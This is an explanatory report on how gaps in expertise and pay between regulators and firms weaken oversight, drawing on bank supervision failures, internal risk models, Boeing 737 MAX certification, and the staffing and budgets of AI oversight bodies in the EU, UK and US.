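Examiners departed further from the prediction when they had better access to the bank. Deviations were larger in on-site examinations than in off-site ones, by 12 percent of the average deviation. They were smaller when the examiner's office was at least 50 miles from the bank, by 15 percent of the average. Working on site made little difference for banks with publicly traded shares, about which much is already known. This pattern suggests that some of the deviation reflects real information.

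Banks respond to these judgments. A rating one grade tougher than predicted reduced a bank's assets by 5.9 percent and raised its capital ratio by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Most deviations are much smaller than a full grade. The average is about 0.2 of a grade, and a rating tougher by that much would reduce assets by about 1 percent if the effect is proportional. Unexpectedly lenient ratings preceded a modest rise in bad loans.

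But a large deviation does not prove that the examiner is skilled. Some examiners were consistently tougher than others across banks, and someone who marks every bank down may be no better at spotting the weak ones. Strictness also peaked in 2014, after Congress had tightened banking law, and fell before the bank failures of 2023.

A better test of skill is whether an examiner's judgment predicts what happens to the bank. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, found that the discretionary part of a rating predicts a bank's deterioration better than a simple model using only hard data, so examiners as a group know something useful. But they also disagree in ways that add no information, and machine-learning models forecast more accurately than their ratings on narrow tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend moderate limits on how examiners weigh the subjective parts of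 a rating, which would improve accuracy without hiring more skilled examiners.

Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) concludes, in slides on the newest research, that "examiner experience and proximity matter". The studies described here support the conclusion about proximity better than the one about experience. Beyhaghi and colleagues, for example, measured distance and access to the bank, not how long examiners had done the job or how much they knew.

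Comparisons between state and federal examiners come closer to testing the quality of staff. The two take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can observe how each treats the same bank. Federal examiners are systematically stricter, according to a conference discussion published by Columbia SIPA (2026). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) found that banks report more bad loans and hold more capital under federal regulators. Bank failures were more common in states whose own regulators were more lenient. Staff characteristics and capture by the industry each explained some of the differences between states. Kandrac and Schlusche note that the published version of the study found no relationship between the number of examiners and leniency.

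*Inconsistent Regulators* did not isolate the effect of pay on how strictly examiners supervise. Federal examiners earn far more than state ones, but state regulators may be more lenient because they are closer to local politics or worry more about local lending. In the other studies, supervision changed because of a relocation, a bank's rank in its district or an office closure, none of which changed what examiners earned.

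### Vacancies at Signature Bank

The failure of Signature Bank in March 2023 shows how vacancies, inexperience and pay can combine to weaken supervision. It was the third-largest bank failure in US history and cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $2.5 billion. The bank had more than doubled in size during 2020 and 2021, mostly by taking deposits above the insurance limit. These depositors had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

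FDIC (2023), the agency's review of its own supervision, found that its New York office had been short of staff for years. Since 2020, an average of 40 percent of the office's large-bank examiner positions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The team assigned to Signature Bank had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time and had 17 different members in about six years. When the examiner-in-charge position became vacant, the office advertised it twice and found no qualified applicant. A manager then did the job for much of 2022 on top of existing duties.

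Officials also doubted the skills of their existing staff, whose reports often needed substantial rewriting. In 2022 the office sent more experienced staff to review how Signature's board and managers ran the bank, and this team found fundamental weaknesses. Officials thought the weaknesses had probably existed for years and that earlier teams had missed them. If so, the earlier teams had a comprehension gap, because they had the same legal powers as the team that found the problems. But the bank was also growing and changing, so some of the weaknesses may have been new.

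Pay was one of several causes of the shortage. Officials cited competition from private firms and other regulators that could pay more, the cost of living in New York, and the pandemic. The FDIC's special pay authority had not solved the problem. Examiners could also find easier jobs within the agency at a similar grade, sometimes with more freedom over where they worked. A working group recommended higher pay or grades for examiners-in-charge. That would make the hardest job more attractive than other FDIC jobs, even if banks still paid more.

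More staff would not have fixed every problem. In May 2022, the experienced reviewers told Signature's managers what they had found, but the FDIC did not send the formal letter until January 2023 because it was waiting to finish the previous year's report. In that report, issued in December 2022, the FDIC called the bank's management satisfactory. About 40 days later, it wrote in the letter that the bank's governance needed improvement. The bank's response was due on March 9, and the bank failed on March 12 without having sent one.

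The review attributes Signature's failure mainly to poor management and a depositor run after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It concludes that vacancies and inadequate skills delayed the discovery of weaknesses, but does not conclude that they caused the failure. A team outside the supervision division wrote the review, but an agency reviewing itself may still find it easier to blame a lack of resources than its own decisions. The FDIC's inspector general also recommended that the agency reconsider how it attracts, retains and allocates staff.

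### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had already found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems when it failed, two days before Signature. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 unresolved findings on safety and soundness at the time, triple the average for similar banks. It had taken large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose.

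The Federal Reserve reported that in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they made no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the related rating, but the bank failed before they finished.

Supervisors hesitated most clearly over the bank's governance. A new and larger supervisory team took over in 2021 and soon found that risk management had not kept up with the bank's growth. Late that year, the team considered rating governance deficient. It held back after officials at the San Francisco Fed and in Washington decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors then drafted an agreement requiring the bank to fix its problems, but they had not finalized it when the bank failed.

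Senior officials also received warnings. In December 2022, the team told the leaders of the San Francisco Fed and staff in Washington in a memo that liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession. In February 2023, a briefing for the Federal Reserve Board named the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

An expertise gap cannot fully explain this. The team had reached the right conclusion about governance more than a year before the failure, and a more skilled team would have faced the same requests for evidence. The Federal Reserve review describes a culture that valued consensus and gathering evidence. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it. Michael Barr, who led the review, took charge of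 supervision after this change in approach, so the review's criticism of it is not entirely neutral.

Even so, staffing and expertise probably contributed, especially before 2021. Supervisors spent over 40 percent fewer hours on the bank in 2020 than in 2017, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Across the Federal Reserve, supervisory staff fell 3 percent from 2016 to 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew 37 percent, leaving about 29 percent fewer supervisors per dollar of assets. The bank's examiners generally came from teams that dealt with smaller banks and may have lacked experience with one this large. The Fed also waited to staff the new team until the bank had formally passed the size threshold for closer supervision, according to Banking Exchange.

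Supervisors made some mistakes because they misunderstood the bank's condition. They used a standard measure that counted most of its deposits as stable, although the deposits were large, uninsured and concentrated among technology firms. When the bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, it called the shortfall "operational", and supervisors accepted that. More expert supervisors might have recognized that the shortfall violated a liquidity rule and that they should demand immediate action.

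The hesitation over the downgrade is harder to fix by hiring. In its slides, Columbia SIPA lists higher thresholds for formal findings among the current changes in bank supervision, and warns that supervision works best when supervisors act early. Supporters of the higher thresholds expect them to focus examiners on material financial risks and spare banks unnecessary work. But at Silicon Valley Bank, examiners found governance problems in 2021, before the heaviest financial losses, when a high standard of proof was hardest to meet.

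## How does a lack of expertise make a regulator depend on the firm?

Supervisors accepted Silicon Valley Bank's own explanation for its failed liquidity tests. Researchers have proposed four reasons why regulators defer to firms in this way. An agency may be unable to afford its own expertise, its officials may hide what they do not understand, firms may send more material than anyone can check, or officials may trust people whose status and outlook impress them. None requires a bribe, and only the second requires anyone to act in bad faith. In two well-documented cases, banks' internal risk models and the Boeing 737 MAX, firms also understated or hid risks, and regulators did not know enough to notice in time.

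### When knowledge costs too much

The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) that building expertise costs an agency more in more complex fields. Agencies in those fields are therefore more likely to rely on what the industry tells them or to leave the activity unregulated.

Suppose a strict limit on a chemical would prevent $80 million of harm and a lax limit would prevent $20 million. The manufacturer says that only the lax limit is technically feasible. If the agency could disprove this with $5 million of tests, it should run them. If the tests would cost $90 million, it should accept the lax limit, which is still better than no rule. The manufacturer then gains from the agency's ignorance, even though the agency is honest and chooses sensibly. McCarty calls such gains "expertise rents", according to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's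 review of the book that contains McCarty's chapter.

In a later model, from *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the agency can learn about the field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the field becomes more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm wants. The firm also puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because the agency could use the results against it. A stricter regulator could therefore learn less. For example, a bank may put less work into a system for predicting losses if better predictions could give its supervisor a reason to demand more capital.

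Wallach objects to two assumptions behind McCarty's earlier results: that an agency can get accurate knowledge if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they cause. If firms do not understand the harm either, an agency that relies on them can be badly wrong even when they tell it everything they know.

### When officials hide their confusion

*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models a bank that tries to persuade a regulator not to tighten its rules. The bank knows whether it is good or bad, but the regulator does not. In the paper's numerical example, 80 percent of the evidence about a good bank is favorable, compared with 20 percent for a bad one. The bank pays to look at one piece of evidence at a time, discards anything unfavorable, and shows the regulator the first favorable piece it finds.

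The regulator knows that the bank is selecting its evidence, but can still learn something from it. A bad bank has to search four times as long as a good one, on average, to find a favorable argument, so some bad banks give up. But few give up when avoiding regulation is worth a lot. If the regulator accepted any favorable argument, hearing one would raise its confidence that the bank is good from 50 to only 51.5 percent, below the 60 percent it needs to leave the bank alone.

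The regulator therefore accepts only arguments above a minimum level of complexity. Fewer arguments qualify, so finding one takes more effort and more of the bad banks drop out. If the bank can follow arguments up to 0.7 on a complexity scale from 0 to 1, the minimum is 0.43. At that level, about 99 percent of good banks and 66 percent of bad ones find an acceptable argument, which gives the regulator exactly the 60 percent confidence it needs.

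If some officials can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5, a bank can show them a more complex argument that counts against it and hope they do not notice. An expert would either accept the argument or refute it, so an official who does neither reveals a lack of skill, which lowers the official's future pay. An official who approves the bank risks embarrassment only if it later gets into trouble, and even that is ambiguous evidence of a mistake, because good banks sometimes fail too. Less expert officials therefore accept arguments they do not understand. When banks are much more sophisticated than these officials, the officials' decisions are hardly better than if they had heard no arguments.

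In the model, if officials have no reason to hide their limits, they tell the bank what they can follow and accept only simpler arguments, and their decisions are exactly as good as an expert's. The expertise gap therefore does harm only because officials conceal it. This result assumes that simple arguments are as informative as complex ones, which may not hold for a bank whose main risk lies in derivatives that only a specialist can value.

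Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, a smaller gap in skill and pay between regulators and bankers, and protection for officials from career pressure. Formal protections such as a fixed term would only partly relieve that pressure, because an official who is protected from dismissal can still look incompetent to colleagues and future employers. The paper gives no direct evidence that officials behave as the model predicts. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because people who hide their confusion are unlikely to report it.

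### When there is too much to read

Firms can also overwhelm competent agency staff with information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies write rules, using examples from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit, but it does not limit how much they submit or make them pay for the time the agency spends reading it. Appeals courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs.

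The process then tends to favor whoever has the most lawyers and technical staff:

1. Firms send detailed comments, studies and follow-up letters, partly to prepare for a possible lawsuit.
2. Public interest groups cannot afford to keep up, or cannot explain such technical issues to their donors, and they drop out.
3. The agency loses the opponents who would have challenged the firms' claims and pointed out which issues mattered.
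4. Its staff face a one-sided record and threats of litigation that come mostly from industry, so they give way on at least some points.

Overworked officials may be relieved to let industry write the rule, since this gets it finished sooner. Wagner argues that the process can work this way even if officials are determined to resist, and even if the firms are not trying to manipulate anyone.

Bank supervisors are less exposed to this problem in one respect, because they can dictate the format of what a bank submits, as they do with the call report. But examiners work in confidence, so outside groups usually can't dispute the bank's account.

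A firm may also mislead a regulator by telling it too little about something complex. *The Tragedy of Complexity* presents a theoretical model and applies it to financial institutions and their regulators. In the model, people pay most attention to things of moderate complexity, so producers make well-understood products too complex and poorly understood ones too simple. If the theory is right, limiting the length of submissions would help with familiar subjects but could make matters worse for new ones.

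### When officials look up to the firm

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In one experiment Kwak cites, researchers labeled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz. The labels were effectively random, but other players still offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

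A lack of expertise makes this kind of influence stronger, because people rely more on status when they find it hard to learn about a subject themselves. A pay gap may also contribute. In one of Kwak's examples, an official sees a bank's lawyer as having higher status partly because the lawyer earns several times as much. If so, low pay could affect officials' judgment even if they are as skilled as the firm's representatives.

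Officials who work inside a bank may also come to identify with it. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the institution's main bank regulator, thinking this person was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The experiments involved small sums and mostly strangers, so they cannot show how much status affects a decision about a bank. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social ties are scarce. Identity can also make regulators less favorable to industry, as at the EPA, where many staff have strong views about protecting the environment. According to ProMarket, Kwak considers this kind of influence less prevalent today.

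### Which explanations require bad intent?

| Explanation | Does the firm have to mislead anyone? | Do officials have to put themselves first? | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise costs too much (McCarty) | No | No | Money for independent expertise |
| Officials hide their confusion (Hakenes and Schnabel) | Yes, when it presents an argument that it knows counts against it | Yes, to protect their careers | Simpler rules; making it safe to admit ignorance |
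| There is too much to read (Wagner) | No | No | Limits on submissions; advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part |
| Officials look up to the firm (Kwak) | No, though firms can cultivate the relationship | No | Independent experts; staff whose job is to argue the other side |

Regulation can therefore favor a firm without meeting a strict definition of capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term only when the industry intentionally pushes regulation away from the public interest, and argues that observers are too quick to allege capture just because an industry benefits. This definition helps in assigning blame, but an unsafe product does as much damage when a regulator approves it out of ignorance as when it does so as a favor, and rules against bribery and conflicts of interest would address only the favors.

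Some of these explanations also fit the idea of dependence more closely than others. An agency that cannot afford its own tests has only the firm's analysis to rely on. An official who admires a banker could still decide against the bank, but may be less likely to seek a second opinion.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank capital. Its 1988 rules, known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of a loan to an ordinary company, however risky the company was. Banks argued in the 1990s that these rules lagged far behind their own methods of measuring risk, and Hakenes and Schnabel accept that this was partly true. A 1996 amendment let banks use internal models for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Basel II, published in 2004, extended the idea to the risk that borrowers default.

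Under this approach a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. A formula turns the estimate into a risk weight, and

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan.

For a typical corporate loan, a default probability of 2 percent gives a risk weight of about 115 percent, and 1 percent gives about 92 percent. A bank that lends €1 million therefore needs about €92,000 of capital if it estimates the probability at 2 percent, and about €74,000 if it estimates 1 percent. Supervisors must approve the model, but the bank builds it and gains from a low estimate.

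Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany and found that banks systematically underreported risk. Banks with more to gain underreported it more, and large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* measured the size of the error by using Germany's introduction of the approach in stages. Default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet had significantly lower risk weights. In the example above, a bank that estimated the risk at 1 percent when it was really 2 percent would hold about a fifth less capital than the formula requires.

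Some of these errors could have been honest, since models built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a crisis. But honest errors should not be larger at banks with more to gain. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new approach, which suggests that they recognized extra risk that their reported estimates left out.

A supervisor with full access to one bank's records could still struggle to prove this. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and predicts that 1 percent will default in a year, but the true risk is 1.5 percent. The supervisor should see about 15 defaults instead of 10. But if the bank's estimate were correct, 15 or more defaults would occur by chance in about 8 percent of years. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so the bank could plausibly blame the economy. The researchers had an advantage over any single examiner because they could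 compare loans across many banks.

The case fits McCarty's argument well, because it would be very expensive for a supervisor to build its own model of every large bank's loans. Hakenes and Schnabel use the case to motivate their theory, but no one knows how many supervisors approved models they did not understand. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models in 2004 in return for new powers to oversee the banks. Kwak notes that the commission barely used those powers, so the problem there was at least partly a lack of will or staff.

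In a brief for the Cato Institute, the German study's researchers conclude that banks' overall credit risk increased, contrary to the reform's aim, and that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. The Basel Committee chose a compromise in 2017. Banks may still use internal models, but their total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. A supervisor can enforce that floor without understanding the model. A simple rule has a drawback, though, since a bank that must hold the same capital against safe and risky loans has a reason to choose the risky ones, which usually earn more interest.

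### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

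The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work. The FAA once chose individual engineers at the manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who did this work for the FAA.

Boeing's share of the work grew as the project went on. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while around 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit.

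The same panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was not involved closely enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the tail's stabilizer at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not, so part of the information gap was inside the agency.

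### What Boeing hid and what the FAA could not judge

A House committee that investigated the aircraft for 18 months found several cases in which Boeing concealed information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result, although its own safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about 4 seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

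Expertise helps people ask the right questions, although it could not have told FAA engineers about a test result they had never seen. In 2015 a Boeing engineer who represented the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An FAA specialist who knew how the system worked could have asked the same question and refused to proceed without a good answer. But the FAA delegated so much that its own specialists were less likely to be in a position to ask.

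Some of the FAA's failures occurred even though the agency understood the risks and Boeing had not concealed them. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, including on how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It still let the aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on new software. More skilled engineers would not have helped unless managers had listened to them.

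Higher pay might not have helped much either. Congress has let the FAA run its own personnel system since 1996, so it already had more freedom to set pay than most federal agencies.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and must assign FAA advisers to them.
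- Managers at the manufacturer may not interfere with these people's work, and the company faces fines if they do.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions about new critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.

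The act also authorized money for the FAA to recruit engineers, software specialists and experts in human behavior. Disclosure would have revealed how powerful MCAS had become, and the check on assumptions might have exposed the unrealistic 4-second response time. But the FAA still needs people who can tell when a feature is new and critical, because a manufacturer may again describe such a feature as a small change to something familiar.

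### When delegation works

The best argument for delegation is that firms know more than their regulators. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than any outsider could, and in 2019 the acting head of the FAA told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA would have had to hire many of those people from the manufacturers. The European Union's AI code lets developers choose and justify their own safety measures for similar reasons.

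*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) describes forms of self-regulation ranging from private arrangements with no legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces, so evidence that banks misused internal models does not count against every kind of self-assessment. Keeping industry at a distance is not always an improvement either. In Tai's formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, interest groups produce more information when they have some chance of influencing the official who receives it. Like McCarty's warning about strict regulators, this result is theoretical and does not show how much influence is worth tolerating.

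Self-assessment is most likely to be honest when the regulator audits it. A firm that thinks only about money will report accurately if

*a* × *d* × *F* > *g*,

where *a* is the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit detects a false report, *F* the penalty and *g* what the firm gains by misreporting. Suppose a false report is worth $10 million, the penalty is $50 million and the regulator audits half of all reports. If its auditors detect 80 percent of false reports, the expected penalty is $20 million and honesty pays. If they detect only 10 percent, the expected penalty is $2.5 million and it does not. The less expert agency would need a penalty of more than $200 million to get the same honesty.

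Delegation with audits can therefore reduce the number of experts a regulator needs, but the remaining experts must be very good. An agency that delegates because it has no experts probably cannot tell whether delegation is working.

Audits are also more useful when mistakes can be detected early and at low cost. If a factory misreports its emissions, an inspector with a sensor can find out the same day. A false default estimate may take years to emerge, and the error in Boeing's safety analysis became obvious only when aircraft crashed. Dickinson would rather rely on general-purpose law, such as lawsuits over harm. Courts do not need to understand a product before it goes on sale, but they usually act after someone has been harmed. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in its 2021 settlement, but the prospect of such a penalty had not made the aircraft safe.

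The people who carry out the assessment also need protection from their own managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of the responding employees who represented the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. An employee under such pressure may know what is wrong and still not tell the regulator.

Finally, the regulator needs a way to act when it does not understand the firm's explanation. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, less expert officials make good decisions as long as they can admit their limits and insist on an argument they can follow. This is easiest when the firm cannot proceed without approval. The FAA can withhold a certificate until a manufacturer answers its questions, although that power was of little use for MCAS because too few of its staff knew what to ask. Bank supervisors are in a weaker position because the bank is already taking deposits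 while they assess whether it is safe.

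## How wide is the gap between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, pay technical staff in Europe about four times as much as the European Union's AI Office does, before counting shares. They pay about twice as much as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has still hired many strong researchers but has no legal power over the developers. The AI Office has strong powers but a small technical team. The American body that tests AI models has little money and depends on developers' cooperation.

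### Pay for technical staff

*Regulating AI Agents* compares annual base pay at the two European bodies, the leading developers' European offices, and METR, a private organization that tests what AI models can do on their own.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 | $49,000 to $74,000 (policy); $58,000 to $101,000 (legal) |
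| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | No figure |
| Leading developers' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 | $199,000 to $290,000 |

At the midpoint of each pay range, the developers pay technical staff 4.1 times as much as the AI Office does, 2.2 times as much as the British institute and 1.2 times as much as METR. The British ratio is close to Schwarcz's two-to-one estimate for finance, but Schwarcz counted bonuses and these figures exclude shares.

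An AI company employee's shares can be worth more than their salary. Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. A base salary of $422,000 would be less than half of such a package.

The figures also come from different kinds of sources, so they are only roughly comparable. Pay figures for the two public bodies come largely from official pay scales, while the developers' come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, websites where employees report their own salaries. Employees who report may not be typical, and jobs with the same title may differ in seniority.

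Taxes narrow the gap for the AI Office, whose staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax and may also receive allowances. If an official on $109,000 paid 20 percent in tax and a developer's employee on $241,000 paid 40 percent, the employee would earn 2.2 times as much before tax but only 1.7 times as much after.

Britain pays its technical specialists well by government standards, but not its lawyers and policy staff, who could earn three to four times as much at an AI developer. This pay gap may matter little to an institute that doesn't issue orders, but a regulator that has to defend its decisions in court needs good lawyers as much as good engineers.

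General technology regulators face the same problem. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, pays its lawyers on the General Schedule, so their salaries are capped at $197,200. The developers' policy and legal roles in Europe start at about $199,000, even though salaries there tend to be lower than in the United States.

### How the British institute recruits on half the pay

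By August 2025 the AI Security Institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The technical staff include Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join. Jade Leung, another early recruit, had worked at OpenAI. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced her new post in September. The institute's success in building this team shows that a two-to-one pay gap does not make it impossible to hire skilled people.

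Part of the explanation is that the institute's pay is low only by industry standards. Its lowest technical salary is higher than the AI Office's highest. Someone who cares about the work may accept $175,000 instead of $330,000, but not $80,000.

The institute can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, while the AI Office has to hire EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have European nationality, and that many of them prefer London or Paris to Brussels, or move to the United States.

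Recruitment at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The British government, by contrast, freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, compares it to "great startups within government".

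The work also differs, because the institute's researchers study advanced models, sometimes before release, and do not have to enforce a law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, suggests that many of them focus entirely on the models. Researchers may find that more attractive than checking whether a company complies with the law. If so, becoming a regulator might make their institute less appealing.

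London and Brussels differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the institute's success comes from its higher pay. The AI Office has also hired good people at its lower salaries. Its safety unit recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two AI Office staff moved the other way in 2025.

Irving and Leung could presumably have earned far more than the institute pays, and most people in their position stayed in industry. An agency that needs 90 specialists can look for the few who would accept such a pay cut. That approach might fail if the agency needed 900, or if it had to keep them for ten years while their friends' shares gained value.

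### Small teams and unequal budgets

Only some of the AI Office's staff oversee developers, because its six units include ones for robotics and socially useful AI. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them work in the safety unit, and most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. According to Politis, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people combined in August 2026, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027.

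The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Office will fall well short of these numbers even if it fills every new post.

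It is hard to know how many people the safety unit needs. METR employed 30 people and worked almost entirely on the risks of models acting on their own. The safety unit also has to consider biological weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. But it does not have to repeat every test a developer has done, and it can call on a panel of 60 outside scientists. An office with 40 excellent evaluators could check the few results that matter most.

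The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its entire budget would cover 29 salaries at METR's top rate.

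CAISI's budget has been the same for three years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would double it to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year. At a hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to the government for "tours of duty", much like the US Tech Force's two-year terms.

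CAISI has had problems with leadership as well as money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Control of the center has been shifting as well. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the center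 more influence and perhaps more money. In either case, outside researchers can no longer check the center's work if it does not publish.

Britain, by contrast, promised its institute an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about two years of the institute's current budget, judging by the Associated Press comparison. The government also announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to guard against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources to it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is separate from the institute and does not regulate either company, but the government may hesitate to quarrel with companies that supply up to two-thirds of the laboratory's resources.

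### Computing power and access to models

Evaluators need computers as well as people. The AI Security Institute reported in March 2026 that larger evaluation budgets revealed higher success rates on hacking tasks, a result that *Regulating AI Agents* cites. One reason is that rare successes take many attempts to find. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts at a task, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

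1 − 0.98*ⁿ*.

The chance that the model succeeds at least once is 18 percent with 10 attempts and 98 percent with 200. An agency that can afford only 10 attempts will probably conclude that the model cannot do the task.

The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. In 2026 it was still unclear how the AI Office would get enough computing power for its evaluations, and the AI Act offers no guidance. The office could rent computers from a commercial cloud provider, but some tests use sensitive data or push a model toward dangerous behavior, which makes an outside provider a security risk. Some cloud providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models, so the office could end up paying a company it oversees for the computers it needs to evaluate that company's models.

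Access to the models is a harder problem than computing power. Car regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, as the US highway safety agency does, but an AI evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model. The British institute therefore depends on developers to grant access, which they often do. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to have access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the debate).

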